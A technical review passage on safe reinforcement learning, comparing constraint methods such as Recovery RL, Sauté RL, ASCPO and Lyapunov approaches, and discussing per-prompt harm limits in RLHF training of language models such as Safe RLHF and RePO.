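Zhou and colleagues found that Objective Suppression worked better when combined with other methods, and their experiments build on *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). Recovery RL trains two policies. The *task policy* maximises reward, and the *recovery policy* minimises the safety critic's estimate of future violations. At every step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
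2. The safety critic estimates the action's Q_C.
3. If the estimate is at most ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses another.

On an icy road with ε = 0.01, the task policy might propose driving fast. The critic estimates a Q_C of 0.05, which is above ε, so the recovery policy slows the car down.

The program records the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, not the one the agent took. For this trip, it records that proposing to drive fast earned 0, so the task policy learns that the proposal gains nothing. Without this relabelling, the task policy can keep proposing blocked actions. In a test by Thananjeyan and colleagues, the agent rarely completed its task without relabelling.

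The formal problem limits Q_C only at the first step, but the switch checks every proposed action, which brings it closer to a pair limit. The recovery policy's own actions need not pass the check, though, and discounting can make a large threshold very permissive. In one navigation task, the cost discount γ was 0.8 and the threshold ε was 0.3. A collision certain to happen six steps later has a Q_C of 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, which is below ε, so the action would pass. With these settings, the switch mainly detects violations in the next few steps.

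The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, so that the agent does not have to discover every danger itself. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot lifted one block without toppling others, the recording had 20,000 steps, including 363 violations, though 1,000 steps were enough for good results. Leaving out this pretraining made performance much worse, while stopping updates after pretraining hurt it much less.

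Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times higher. In the block-lifting task, at least 95% of the remaining violations happened when the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery came too late or failed. On the surgical robot, all of the remaining violations happened while the task policy was in control, because the critic had not detected the danger.

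*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) also estimates how much evidence supports the critic's prediction, to help catch dangers the critic misses. The robot switches to the recovery policy if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. In two simulated tasks and a real one, plugging in a USB connector, this reduced unsafe events by 13% to 57% compared with recovery-based safe reinforcement learning.

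### Combining the two methods

Zhou and colleagues keep Recovery RL's switch and train both policies with the Objective Suppression formula. The switch gives the combined system a limit ε. Suppression makes the task policy less likely to propose risky actions.

The squared penalties may also help the recovery policy balance conflicting risks, because they make it concentrate on whichever danger is greater at the moment. If the risk weights are equal, and the risk of a collision is 0.6 and the risk of falling over is 0.1, the collision penalty is 36 times the falling penalty. It would be only six times as large if penalties were proportional to risk.

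Zhou and colleagues suggest that the combination works because different methods cover different constraints, but both parts rely on the same safety critic. If the critic estimates the risk of driving fast on ice as 0.005 instead of 0.05, the switch allows the action and the formula's penalty shrinks by a factor of 100. Such errors are most likely in rare states, where the critic has little data.

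Their version also leaves out the pretraining that Thananjeyan and colleagues found critical, and trains the critic together with the policies. The experiments therefore cannot show whether suppression would improve on the original Recovery RL.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeExplorer* that relabelling suits the learner in Recovery RL, which can reuse data from any policy, but biases methods that assume the current policy chose every action. In ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot, a version of Recovery RL built on such a method never reached the success threshold. Their own method, which leaves recovery steps out of the policy gradient, reached it in all ten runs, but in only two when they put those steps back. The Objective Suppression formula is also a policy gradient averaged over the states its own policy visits, so it may have the same bias.

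### A walking robot and a simulated car

Zhou and colleagues tested the combination on two tasks with two constraints each. In Mujoco-Ant, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting randomly placed obstacles or collapsing. In Safe Bench, a simulated car earned reward for progress along its route and had to avoid collisions and stay in its lane. The baselines were Recovery RL alone and a penalty method, which subtracts a fixed, tuned multiple of each risk from the reward.

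| Task | Method | Reward | Collisions | Collapses or out-of-lane events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mujoco-Ant (5 seeds) | Reward penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Mujoco-Ant | Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| Mujoco-Ant | With suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| Mujoco-Ant | With suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |
| Safe Bench (3 seeds) | Reward penalty | 159.4 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
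| Safe Bench | Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Safe Bench | With suppression | 83.2 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

In Mujoco-Ant, suppression with κ = 3 reduced collisions by a third and reward by 5%. With κ = 1, collisions fell by 55% and reward by 8%. Recovery RL alone was very sensitive to the weight on collapsing. If the weight was high, the recovery policy ignored obstacles, and if it was low, the robot tended to collapse in front of them. Zhou and colleagues report that suppression eased this conflict.

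The robot had more collisions and earned more reward with κ = 3 than with the lower setting, even though a higher κ reduces the influence of reward in the formula and so should make the robot more cautious. Two settings are too few to explain this. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that κ still needs tuning and call for a more thorough study of its effect.

In Safe Bench, collisions fell by two thirds and out-of-lane events by about 60%. Reward also fell by a third, which Zhou and colleagues call a "small decrease". Reward measures progress, so some of the improvement may come from the car covering less of its route and having less opportunity to collide. This does not account for all of it, because per unit of reward, collisions still fell by about half and out-of-lane events by about 40%. But the results varied widely between the three training runs. With Recovery RL alone, the standard deviation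 was 0.16 for collisions and 19.8 for out-of-lane events, so both improvements are less than two standard errors.

Neither experiment included a learned multiplier, either a single one for all states or a separate one for each state. The results therefore support adding suppression to Recovery RL, but do not show that the formula is a good replacement for a multiplier network.

### Tests at a self-driving company

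Several of the researchers worked at Nuro, a self-driving company, and also tested a variant on Nuro's data from thousands of miles of real driving. In simulation, the car travelled further than with Recovery RL alone, its collision rate improved by 2%, and harsh braking improved by 38%. Nuro then used the method on real vehicles. Zhou and colleagues say performance there mirrored the simulation, but give no figures.

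The system that Booher and colleagues built at Nuro chooses among candidate paths from a model trained to imitate human drivers. In a public simulator based on real traffic, it had a collision rate of 16.8%, compared with 41.3% for the imitation model's most likely path and 18.0% for an ordinary soft actor-critic learner. But it left the road in 21.7% of cases, compared with 14.2% for the imitation model. The system differs from both baselines in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of suppression.

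Every safety measure in these experiments is an average over episodes or drives, so none can confirm that a limit holds in every state. The lane results can still show a violation, because the UCMDP's formal definition gives a state outside the lane a cost of 1. A car that averages 13 out-of-lane events therefore breaks any pair limit below 1, even though it leaves its lane much less often than under Recovery RL alone.

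## Why trained policies still break the limit, and other ways to enforce it

The policies that Zhou and colleagues trained are not unusual in breaking their limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports tests of five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 25 on the total cost of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. These are some of the results:

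| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-L | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-L | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-L | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-L | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In all nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also broke the average limit, so averaging is only part of the problem. CPO on PointGoal1 met the average limit, but its worst episodes still had costs more than five times the limit.

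The policies took no random actions in these tests, and every episode had a new layout of goals and hazards, so much of the difference between episodes probably comes from the layout. If so, the worst episodes show that the policies break a state limit from some starting states, not just that some episodes were unlucky.

Results were better when robots had to run below a speed limit. On each of four such tasks, at least one method kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. A robot that runs too fast can slow down and still earn reward, whereas hazards in a navigation task may lie on the way to the goal. Crowded hazards may not fully explain the worse navigation results, though, because the worst tenth of episodes in PointGoal1 still averaged 40.9 with a single hazard, compared with 176.9 for eight and 397.2 for sixteen. Each figure comes from one training run, and the multiplier stayed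 at 0.06 throughout, so a higher multiplier might have worked with a single hazard.

Other recent benchmarks provide less information about individual states. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, define their limit for every state, but count a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. They also show that scores from a few training runs are imprecise. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score, and with five runs about 22%. Most results in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* come from three runs.

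*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of 100 test episodes that contain any violation. This measure still pools all starting states, and none of the three papers reports the risk from the worst state.

### Too few visits to rare states

If each visit to a state has a probability p of failure, the chance of n visits without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5%. So 300 visits without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about 1%. If the state occurs once in 1,000 episodes, collecting those visits takes about 300,000 episodes. Any failures along the way raise the number:

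| Failures observed | Visits needed to show a risk below 1% | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 630,000 |

A policy must be well within the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true risk is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 visits without a failure. Testing many states also requires more visits to each. Among 1,000 states with a risk just above 1%, about 50 would pass by luck, and being 95% confident about all of them at once would take nearly 1,000 visits to each.

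Training usually provides far less data. Most runs in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* lasted a million steps, or about 1,000 full-length episodes, so a state that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would come up about once during a run. The 100 test episodes would have a one-in-ten chance of including it. Because V_C depends on the policy, visits under an earlier policy do not count towards the 300.

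Faster simulators shorten the testing. On two tasks, Tomilin and colleagues reached about a million steps per second by running thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. At that speed, simulating 300,000 episodes of 1,000 steps takes five minutes. At 20,000 steps per second, the most that Safety-Gymnasium reached on the same machine, it takes about four hours. Starting every test episode in the rare state would reduce the number of episodes to 300, but the engineer would have to know which state to test and be able to recreate it.

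### Risks that discounting hides

With γ = 0.99, a 5% risk of a crash 200 steps ahead adds only 0.05 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 to V_C, which is within a limit of 0.01. As in the earlier example of a crash 22 steps ahead, if the limit applies to every reachable state, the risk exceeds it later, here about 160 steps before the crash.

A policy can meet even that limit while a small, steady risk adds up. Suppose a car has a 0.0001 chance of crashing at every step. V_C is then about 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.01 in every state, which meets the limit. Yet over 1,000 steps, the car's chance of crashing is nearly 10%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit effectively covers only about the next 100 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 would reduce the permitted risk to about 1% per 1,000 steps, but the safety critic would have to predict ten times as far ahead.

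Discounting also makes test results harder to interpret. The algorithms in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* train their critics on discounted costs, while the tests add up costs without discounting. A total of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted V_C of 2.5. Comparing the critic's output directly with 25 would allow ten times too much cost.

### Critic errors larger than the limit

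Suppose ε is 0.01 and the safety critic can be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction. It may estimate the risk of an action with no risk as 0.02, so the program rejects the action. It may also estimate a risk of 0.025 as 0.005, so the program allows an action with two and a half times the permitted risk. The program may allow or reject any action with a true risk below 0.03, depending on the critic's error.

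Fitting the critic to common states can cause errors of this size. Take the driver on dry and icy roads, with the same crash risks as before but ice on only one trip in 1,000. If the critic has not yet learned to tell the roads apart, its best single estimate is

0.999 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005.

On ice, the critic's estimate is too low by 0.045, which is four and a half times the limit. But the root-mean-square error over all trips is only 0.0014, so the critic looks accurate. It will also improve slowly, because with 256 trips per batch, nearly four in five batches contain no icy trip.

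Small errors can build up too, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. If it settles 0.0001 below every training target, the errors over future steps add up to 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.01, which equals the limit.

One remedy is to train the critic more often on costly steps. In some experiments in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a quarter of each batch came from the tenth of stored steps with the highest immediate costs, but the navigation policies still exceeded the limit. This sampling can also bias the critic when the same action only sometimes has a cost. For example, if 5% of icy trips end in a crash, and each crash is ten times as likely to enter a batch as each safe trip, the critic will estimate the risk at about 34%.

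### States that training did not cover

Random actions make almost every physically possible state reachable. Suppose a car's steering has normally distributed noise, and a deviation of four standard deviations to the right takes it off the road. This happens on about one step in 32,000, or in about 3% of 1,000-step trips. V_C is about 0.003, so the policy meets a state limit of 0.01, but it breaks a pair limit because the swerve has a Q_C of 1. Reducing the noise makes the swerve rarer but does not rule it out.

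*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* avoids the problem by removing the noise for the test, so it tests a different policy from the one that training produced. This makes sense if the engineer will also remove the noise in deployment. Otherwise the test leaves out some states that the deployed policy can reach.

Even if the policy stays the same, it can reach states in deployment that it never reached in training. A situation that occurs on one trip in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never occurring in 1,000 training episodes, but it comes up about once a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day. The safety critic and the multiplier network still return numbers for such a state, based entirely on their training in other states.

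### Violations during training

Training can cause many accidents even if the final policy is safe. In the driving example, the multiplier for ice took 500 icy trips to rise from zero to its correct value of 20. The driver went fast on all of those trips, with a 5% crash risk on each, so the expected number of crashes was 25. This does not matter in a simulator, but it would on a real road. Chow and colleagues also objected that policies trained with a Lagrangian are safe only asymptotically, with little guarantee for the policies used during training.

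*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the limit, and guarantees with a chosen high probability that they all do. The limit is on expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed it, and so can the expected cost from rare starting states.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns which actions still leave a way to stay safe. In tests on a cart balancing a pole and a simulated walking robot whose state has 17 coordinates, it reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established safe-learning methods, with similar or better task performance.

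Avoiding failures during training can make it harder for the safety critic to learn about danger, because it has fewer failures to learn from. Recovery RL used recorded violations for this reason.

### Sauté RL: the remaining budget as part of the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) limits the total cost of every episode instead of its expected value. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down. The budget starts at ε and follows the same rule as in Wachi and colleagues' step limit. In the experiments, the discount factor for costs was 1, so the budget fell by the cost of each step. While the budget is below zero, a fixed penalty n replaces the reward. The result is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with no multiplier, which any standard algorithm can solve.

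The guarantee applies when the penalty is infinite. If the best policy under that penalty has a finite expected loss, it keeps every episode within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so earns more reward. With a finite penalty, a policy may still have a small chance of exceeding the budget. The theory also assumes bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that change smoothly with the state and action.

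For the driver, suppose the budget is below 1, so one crash exceeds it, and a crash brings a total penalty of n. Driving fast is then worth 1 − 0.05n on ice and 1 − 0.005n on a dry road. The driver always goes fast if n is below 20 and never does if n is above 200. For values in between, the driver goes fast only on a dry road, which is the best policy under a pair limit of 0.01. This match is a coincidence, because the method has no setting for an acceptable probability of a crash.

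Sootla and colleagues trained five policies with each method and tested each policy on 100 episodes. In a task where a pendulum had to swing upright, they applied their method to three standard algorithms, and every episode stayed within the budget. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms all exceeded it in some episodes. Even after 500 episodes without a violation, the risk of one could still be about 0.6% per episode.

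A second task, with a double pendulum, shows the danger of limiting just the average cost. Only the starting state was random, yet CPO and TRPO-L favoured performance from some starting states and safety from others. They met the average limit, but their costs varied widely between episodes.

In a Safety Gym task, the new method still produced a few violations. Larger penalties did not always help. In the double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more. The researchers blamed numerical problems, which would make the theorem's infinite penalty hard to approach in practice.

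In tests, policies trained with a budget of 60 sometimes broke the limit when they started with 40 or 80. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 did better, so varying the starting conditions during training can prevent some of the violations caused by gaps in training.

Later benchmarks found much weaker results. In the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, Sauté RL met the average limit in only six of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, compared with 23 for PPO-L and three for an algorithm that ignored costs. A policy that keeps every episode within the budget also meets the average limit, so in the other 18 combinations Sauté RL must have let some episodes exceed the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tried four combinations of budget and penalty on PointGoal1, and none kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit.

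The fixed penalty may be part of the reason. Once the budget falls below zero, it can never recover, and the penalty stays the same whatever the policy does. Two episodes that pass a total cost of 25 at the same step incur the same penalty, even if one ends at 26 and the other at 400. The policy therefore has no incentive to avoid further harm, much like the car that crashes without braking when the limit no longer applies. A penalty that grows with the excess cost would provide that incentive.

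### Bounding the worst step with high probability

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO) limits the highest cost of any single step in an episode. If D is this highest cost and w is the threshold, the constraint is

E[D] + k × Var[D] ≤ w,

where k sets how much weight the variance has. Like CPO, the algorithm restricts each policy update. It uses data from the current policy to calculate upper bounds on the new policy's mean and variance, and chooses an update that keeps their weighted sum within w.

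The guarantee comes from a general inequality about how often a random quantity can exceed its mean. It implies that D stays within w with a probability of at least

1 − 1/(1 + k² × Var[D]).

For a guarantee that covers every policy, the theorem uses the smallest variance that any policy can have, and assumes that it is positive.

Suppose a violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, with w = 0.1 and k = 10. If an episode contains a violation with probability p, the constraint is p + 10p(1 − p) ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most about 0.92%. Without the variance term, p could be 10%. The variance term is useful here, but the theorem's guarantee is much too low. For p = 0.92%, the formula guarantees only that at least 48% of episodes are safe, when about 99% are. For safer policies, the variance is smaller and the guarantee is even weaker. If some policy never causes a violation,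 the smallest variance is zero, and so is the guaranteed probability of a safe episode.

Like an average limit, this one combines all starting states, so it could allow a violation in every episode that begins in a particular state if only 0.9% of episodes begin there.

The program departs from the theorem as well. The exact bounds require maxima over all states, which are hard to estimate, so the researchers replaced some of them with averages and set other terms by hand. The critic was also difficult to train because it has to predict how much further the highest cost so far will rise, and for most steps this is zero. The researchers sampled the training data selectively to reduce this imbalance. They also penalised predictions that rose during an episode, since the true value can only fall, and in four tasks this brought costs close to zero faster.

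The experiments compared ASCPO with 11 other algorithms on 19 tasks, using robots that ranged from a simple point to a walking humanoid. On four tasks with simpler robots, ASCPO was the fastest to reach near-zero cost, while CPO, TRPO-L and a version of Feasible Actor-Critic did not reach it. In a closer comparison on four tasks, ASCPO also had the lowest average cost per episode and kept the highest costs low.

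These results show little about the variance term as a limit, because the researchers set the threshold to zero for every safe method. When costs cannot be negative, a mean of zero implies a variance of zero, so the variance term does not rule out any additional policies. It may still have improved training.

ASCPO's large lead in the overall score also needs careful interpretation, because a small difference in cost can change the score greatly. The score averages three ratios that compare a method with an unconstrained algorithm, and two of them divide by the method's own cost. If the unconstrained algorithm has a cost of 1, reducing a method's cost from 0.02 to 0.01 raises one of these ratios from 50 to 100, which far outweighs any likely difference in reward.

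### Lyapunov functions

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, such as energy, that can only fall as a system runs. Chow and colleagues use one as an upper bound on future cost. They assume that episodes end within a fixed number of steps, and look for a function L with L(s₀) ≤ ε at the starting state s₀. In every state s, the policy then has to satisfy

expected cost now + expected L at the next state ≤ L(s).

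Applying this inequality repeatedly until the end of the episode gives V_C(s) ≤ L(s) for every state, so V_C is at most ε at the starting state.

The advantage is that each condition involves only the action probabilities in one state. With L fixed, the conditions are linear in those probabilities, so they avoid the non-convexity of an ordinary state limit. Chang's reference-policy test is a special case in which L is the reference policy's V_C and every action has to pass separately.

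To construct L, the program needs a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 0.02, ε is 0.1 and an episode lasts 40 steps on average. The baseline leaves 0.08 of the limit unused, or 0.002 per step. L(s) is then the baseline's V_C(s) plus 0.002 times the expected number of remaining steps. A new policy can use this allowance to earn more reward, and then becomes the baseline for the next round. If the calculations are exact, every policy used during training meets the limit, as does the final one.

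Chow and colleagues also consider dividing the spare budget unevenly to maximize the total allowance over all states. This gives the whole budget to the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visits that state once in 1,000 episodes, the allowance there is 0.08/0.001 = 80. This allocation meets the limit at the start but recreates the problem with averaging, because the rarest state can be the most dangerous. Requiring L(s) ≤ ε in every state would make the method enforce a state limit, provided the baseline meets that limit too.

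The researchers prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to it, but this condition is hard to check without knowing the optimum. On a two-dimensional planning task, their algorithms balanced reward and safety better than common alternatives. In larger tasks, they have to estimate L from experience, so errors in the safety critic can undermine the guarantee.

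### Limiting the chance that a trip fails

A *joint chance constraint* requires a whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least α. It applies no discounting, so a crash near the end counts as much as one at the start. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the usual version of this constraint, the best policy may steer the system into avoidable failure.

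In the simplest example, a system can do nothing, which takes no effort but always fails, or make an attempt, which takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate α is 0.25, the policy with the least expected effort makes an attempt only half the time, because that is enough to meet the requirement. In a larger example, a delivery robot with a required success rate of 60% sometimes stays near its starting point to save energy.

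The method fixes this by leaving failed trips out of the effort total. If it counted every successful trip, though, the policy could lower the total by crashing whenever a trip began to take too much effort. The method can therefore also leave out successful trips that take too much effort, as long as the successful trips it counts make up at least a share α of all trips. In the simple example, always making an attempt is now among the best policies, and half the trips succeed.

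Schmid and colleagues solve the problem by adding the effort so far to the state, together with a final decision on whether to count the trip. This gives an ordinary CMDP with a single multiplier. They assume the problem has a solution, effort is never negative, and effort and the transition probabilities change continuously. Their planning method also requires a model of the system.

They tested it on a simulated robot that had 15 steps to reach a target. The table gives the average effort on successful trips when the required success rate was 60%.

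| Environment | Usual version | New version, planning | New version, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a narrow gap | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

With the usual version, failed trips took less than 1 unit of effort on average because the robot hardly moved. With the new version and planning, they took 4.1 to 6.9 units because most failures happened during real attempts. Reinforcement learning did worse than planning in three of the four environments and never learned to use the narrow gap. The robot earned its success reward only at the end of a trip, which makes learning difficult.

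The planning method divides the state space into cells, which introduces an error in the success rate. Schmid and colleagues prove a bound on this error that shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells, so an engineer can compensate by planning for a slightly higher success rate. However, halving the width multiplies the number of cells by four when the state has two coordinates and by about 1,000 when it has ten.

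A joint chance constraint limits the probability of a crash over the whole trip, measured from the starting state. If α is 0.99, the policy may still reach a state from which it is certain to crash, provided this happens on at most 1% of trips. A pair limit would forbid any action that makes a crash certain. It would also stop the policy from choosing to fail. In the simplest example, a limit of 0.75 on the probability of failure rules out doing nothing, which always fails, but allows the attempt, which fails half the time.

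## Limits on every prompt in language-model training

Language-model training can also limit harm either on average across prompts or on every prompt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.

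The prompt is the starting state of a Markov decision process. Each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the next state is the text so far. The reward arrives with the last token.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a limit on harm. Their crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these labels to train a *cost model*, whose output C(x, y) is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They first stated their aim as

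maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the model can give.

This is the pair limit with ε = 0. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so without discounting, the Q_C of the last token is the cost of the finished answer. The Q_C of an earlier token is the average cost of the answers that could follow, so it meets the limit whenever all those answers do.

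Dai and colleagues considered this limit difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning. They instead limited the average cost over all prompts and answers, using a single multiplier to enforce the limit. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of its answers to their evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

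### How a safe answer can offset a harmful one

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) used two prompts to illustrate a problem they call "safety compensation". The answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to the other has a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one of its answers is harmful.

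In the driving examples, costs were never negative, so an average limit of zero ruled out all risk. In language-model training, an average limit of zero still allows harm, because a very safe answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

To test this, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost left about a third of the answers in each batch unsafe. Their own method left only a few unsafe answers.

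### Counting only positive costs

Their method, *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. Writing C⁺ for the larger of C and 0, the constraint becomes

average of C⁺(x, y) = 0.

Nonnegative numbers average to zero only if all of them are zero. So if C⁺ averages zero, every answer the model can give has a cost of zero or less. In the two-prompt example, the values of C⁺ are 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 shows that there is a violation.

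Which limit the program enforces depends on when it replaces negative values with zero. The table compares the three options on the two-prompt example and on a variant where the second prompt's answer has a cost of −5 or 3 with equal probability.

| Negative values become zero | Limit enforced | Costs −10 and 5 | Costs −10 and (−5 or 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After averaging over everything | Average limit | 0 | 0 |
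| After averaging over each prompt's answers | State limit | 2.5 | 0 |
| Before any averaging | Limit on every answer | 2.5 | 0.75 |

RePO maximises

average R − β × (distance from the starting model) − λ × average C⁺,

where the distance term, weighted by β, keeps the model from changing too much. As with the exact penalty in SafeRL-Kit, one λ is enough for all prompts because safe answers have no penalty. The difference is that RePO penalises each harmful answer, not the expected cost in a state.

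After each batch, the program adds a multiple of the batch's average C⁺ to λ. This average is never negative, so λ never decreases. In the two-prompt example, an ordinary multiplier would fall because the average cost is −2.5, while RePO's λ would rise.

In practice, the program splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It updates the model to increase reward alone on the safe answers, and (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) on the unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B to keep it from growing too fast.

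### Why Peng and colleagues avoid duality

The average of C⁺ cannot be negative, so no policy meets the limit with a margin, and Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore do not rely on strong duality, and they call λ a penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier. Their theorem needs only the first step of the Lagrangian method, which is that the policy with the best value at its own worst λ solves the original problem. This step holds without Slater's condition.

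A small example shows what goes wrong with a fixed multiplier. Suppose a prompt has a safe answer with a reward of 0 and a harmful one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The starting model gives each half the time, and β = 1. Using the standard formula for the best policy under such a distance term, the chance of the harmful answer is

e^(1 − λ) / (1 + e^(1 − λ)),

which is 1.8% for λ = 5 and 0.012% for λ = 10, but never zero. As with the driver whose only permitted speed was zero, the duality gap is zero but no finite λ is enough.

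The theorem doesn't prove that RePO finds the best policy. The program alternates between small changes to the model and to λ, and the cap on λ keeps the penalty finite.

### Results on two small models

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO, like Safe RLHF, uses an average limit, and it trains on preference data in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. They scored some answers with a cost model from Dai and colleagues' project and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge others.

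| Starting model | Training | Within the limit, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

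RePO had the highest share of safe answers in every comparison, but some of its answers were still unsafe. With Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's answers had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit of zero, yet more than 9% of them exceeded it.

The two judges' figures are far apart, but mostly because they scored different prompts. The cost model scored only the test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts. GPT-4o judged answers to 100 of those prompts and to four other sets. These are its results for Alpaca-7B:

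| Prompts | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Malicious instructions | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| Controversial topics | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Hate speech | 42.7% | 66.7% |
| Physical safety | 22.0% | 49.0% |

On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o's safety figure for RePO, 94.0%, is close to the cost model's 96.1%. The overall figure is therefore lower mainly because the model was less safe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The physical-safety prompts were the hardest. One asks for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque, so the model has to recognise the danger in a request with no obviously harmful words.

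The comparison with Safe RLHF does not isolate the effect of changing C to C⁺, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already trained. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions themselves, but the language model's learning rate was 2.5 times higher with RePO. The experiment on prompts with an average cost already below zero is better evidence for the averaging argument.

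The tests also used only one answer per prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 20 tries, a single try misses it 95% of the time. The share of prompts that always get a safe answer may therefore be lower than the 96.1% score.

### Is a limit on every answer too brittle?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) objected in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that enforcing safety on each answer would require a worst-case constraint over all possible answers, which would make optimisation brittle. They gave the objection one sentence and did not test it.

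Their own method uses a fixed λ and the penalty λ × max(average cost − ε, 0). It averages the costs before comparing them with the limit, so costs of −10 and 5 would pass a limit of zero. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, but a harmless answer scoring 0.05 could still offset a harmful one scoring 0.9 if the limit were 0.5. They criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, and call guarantees for individual prompts essential against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

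A large enough λ provably keeps the average cost within a chosen tolerance of the limit. The paper's value for λ is too small by a factor of two if rewards can be both positive and negative. Even with a corrected value, the theorem does not cover individual answers.

RePO shows that training can apply a limit to every answer without targeting only the worst one. Its penalty averages the violations in a batch, so every unsafe answer contributes to the update. Peng and colleagues did not report the instability that the objection predicts, although their evidence is limited to two small models.

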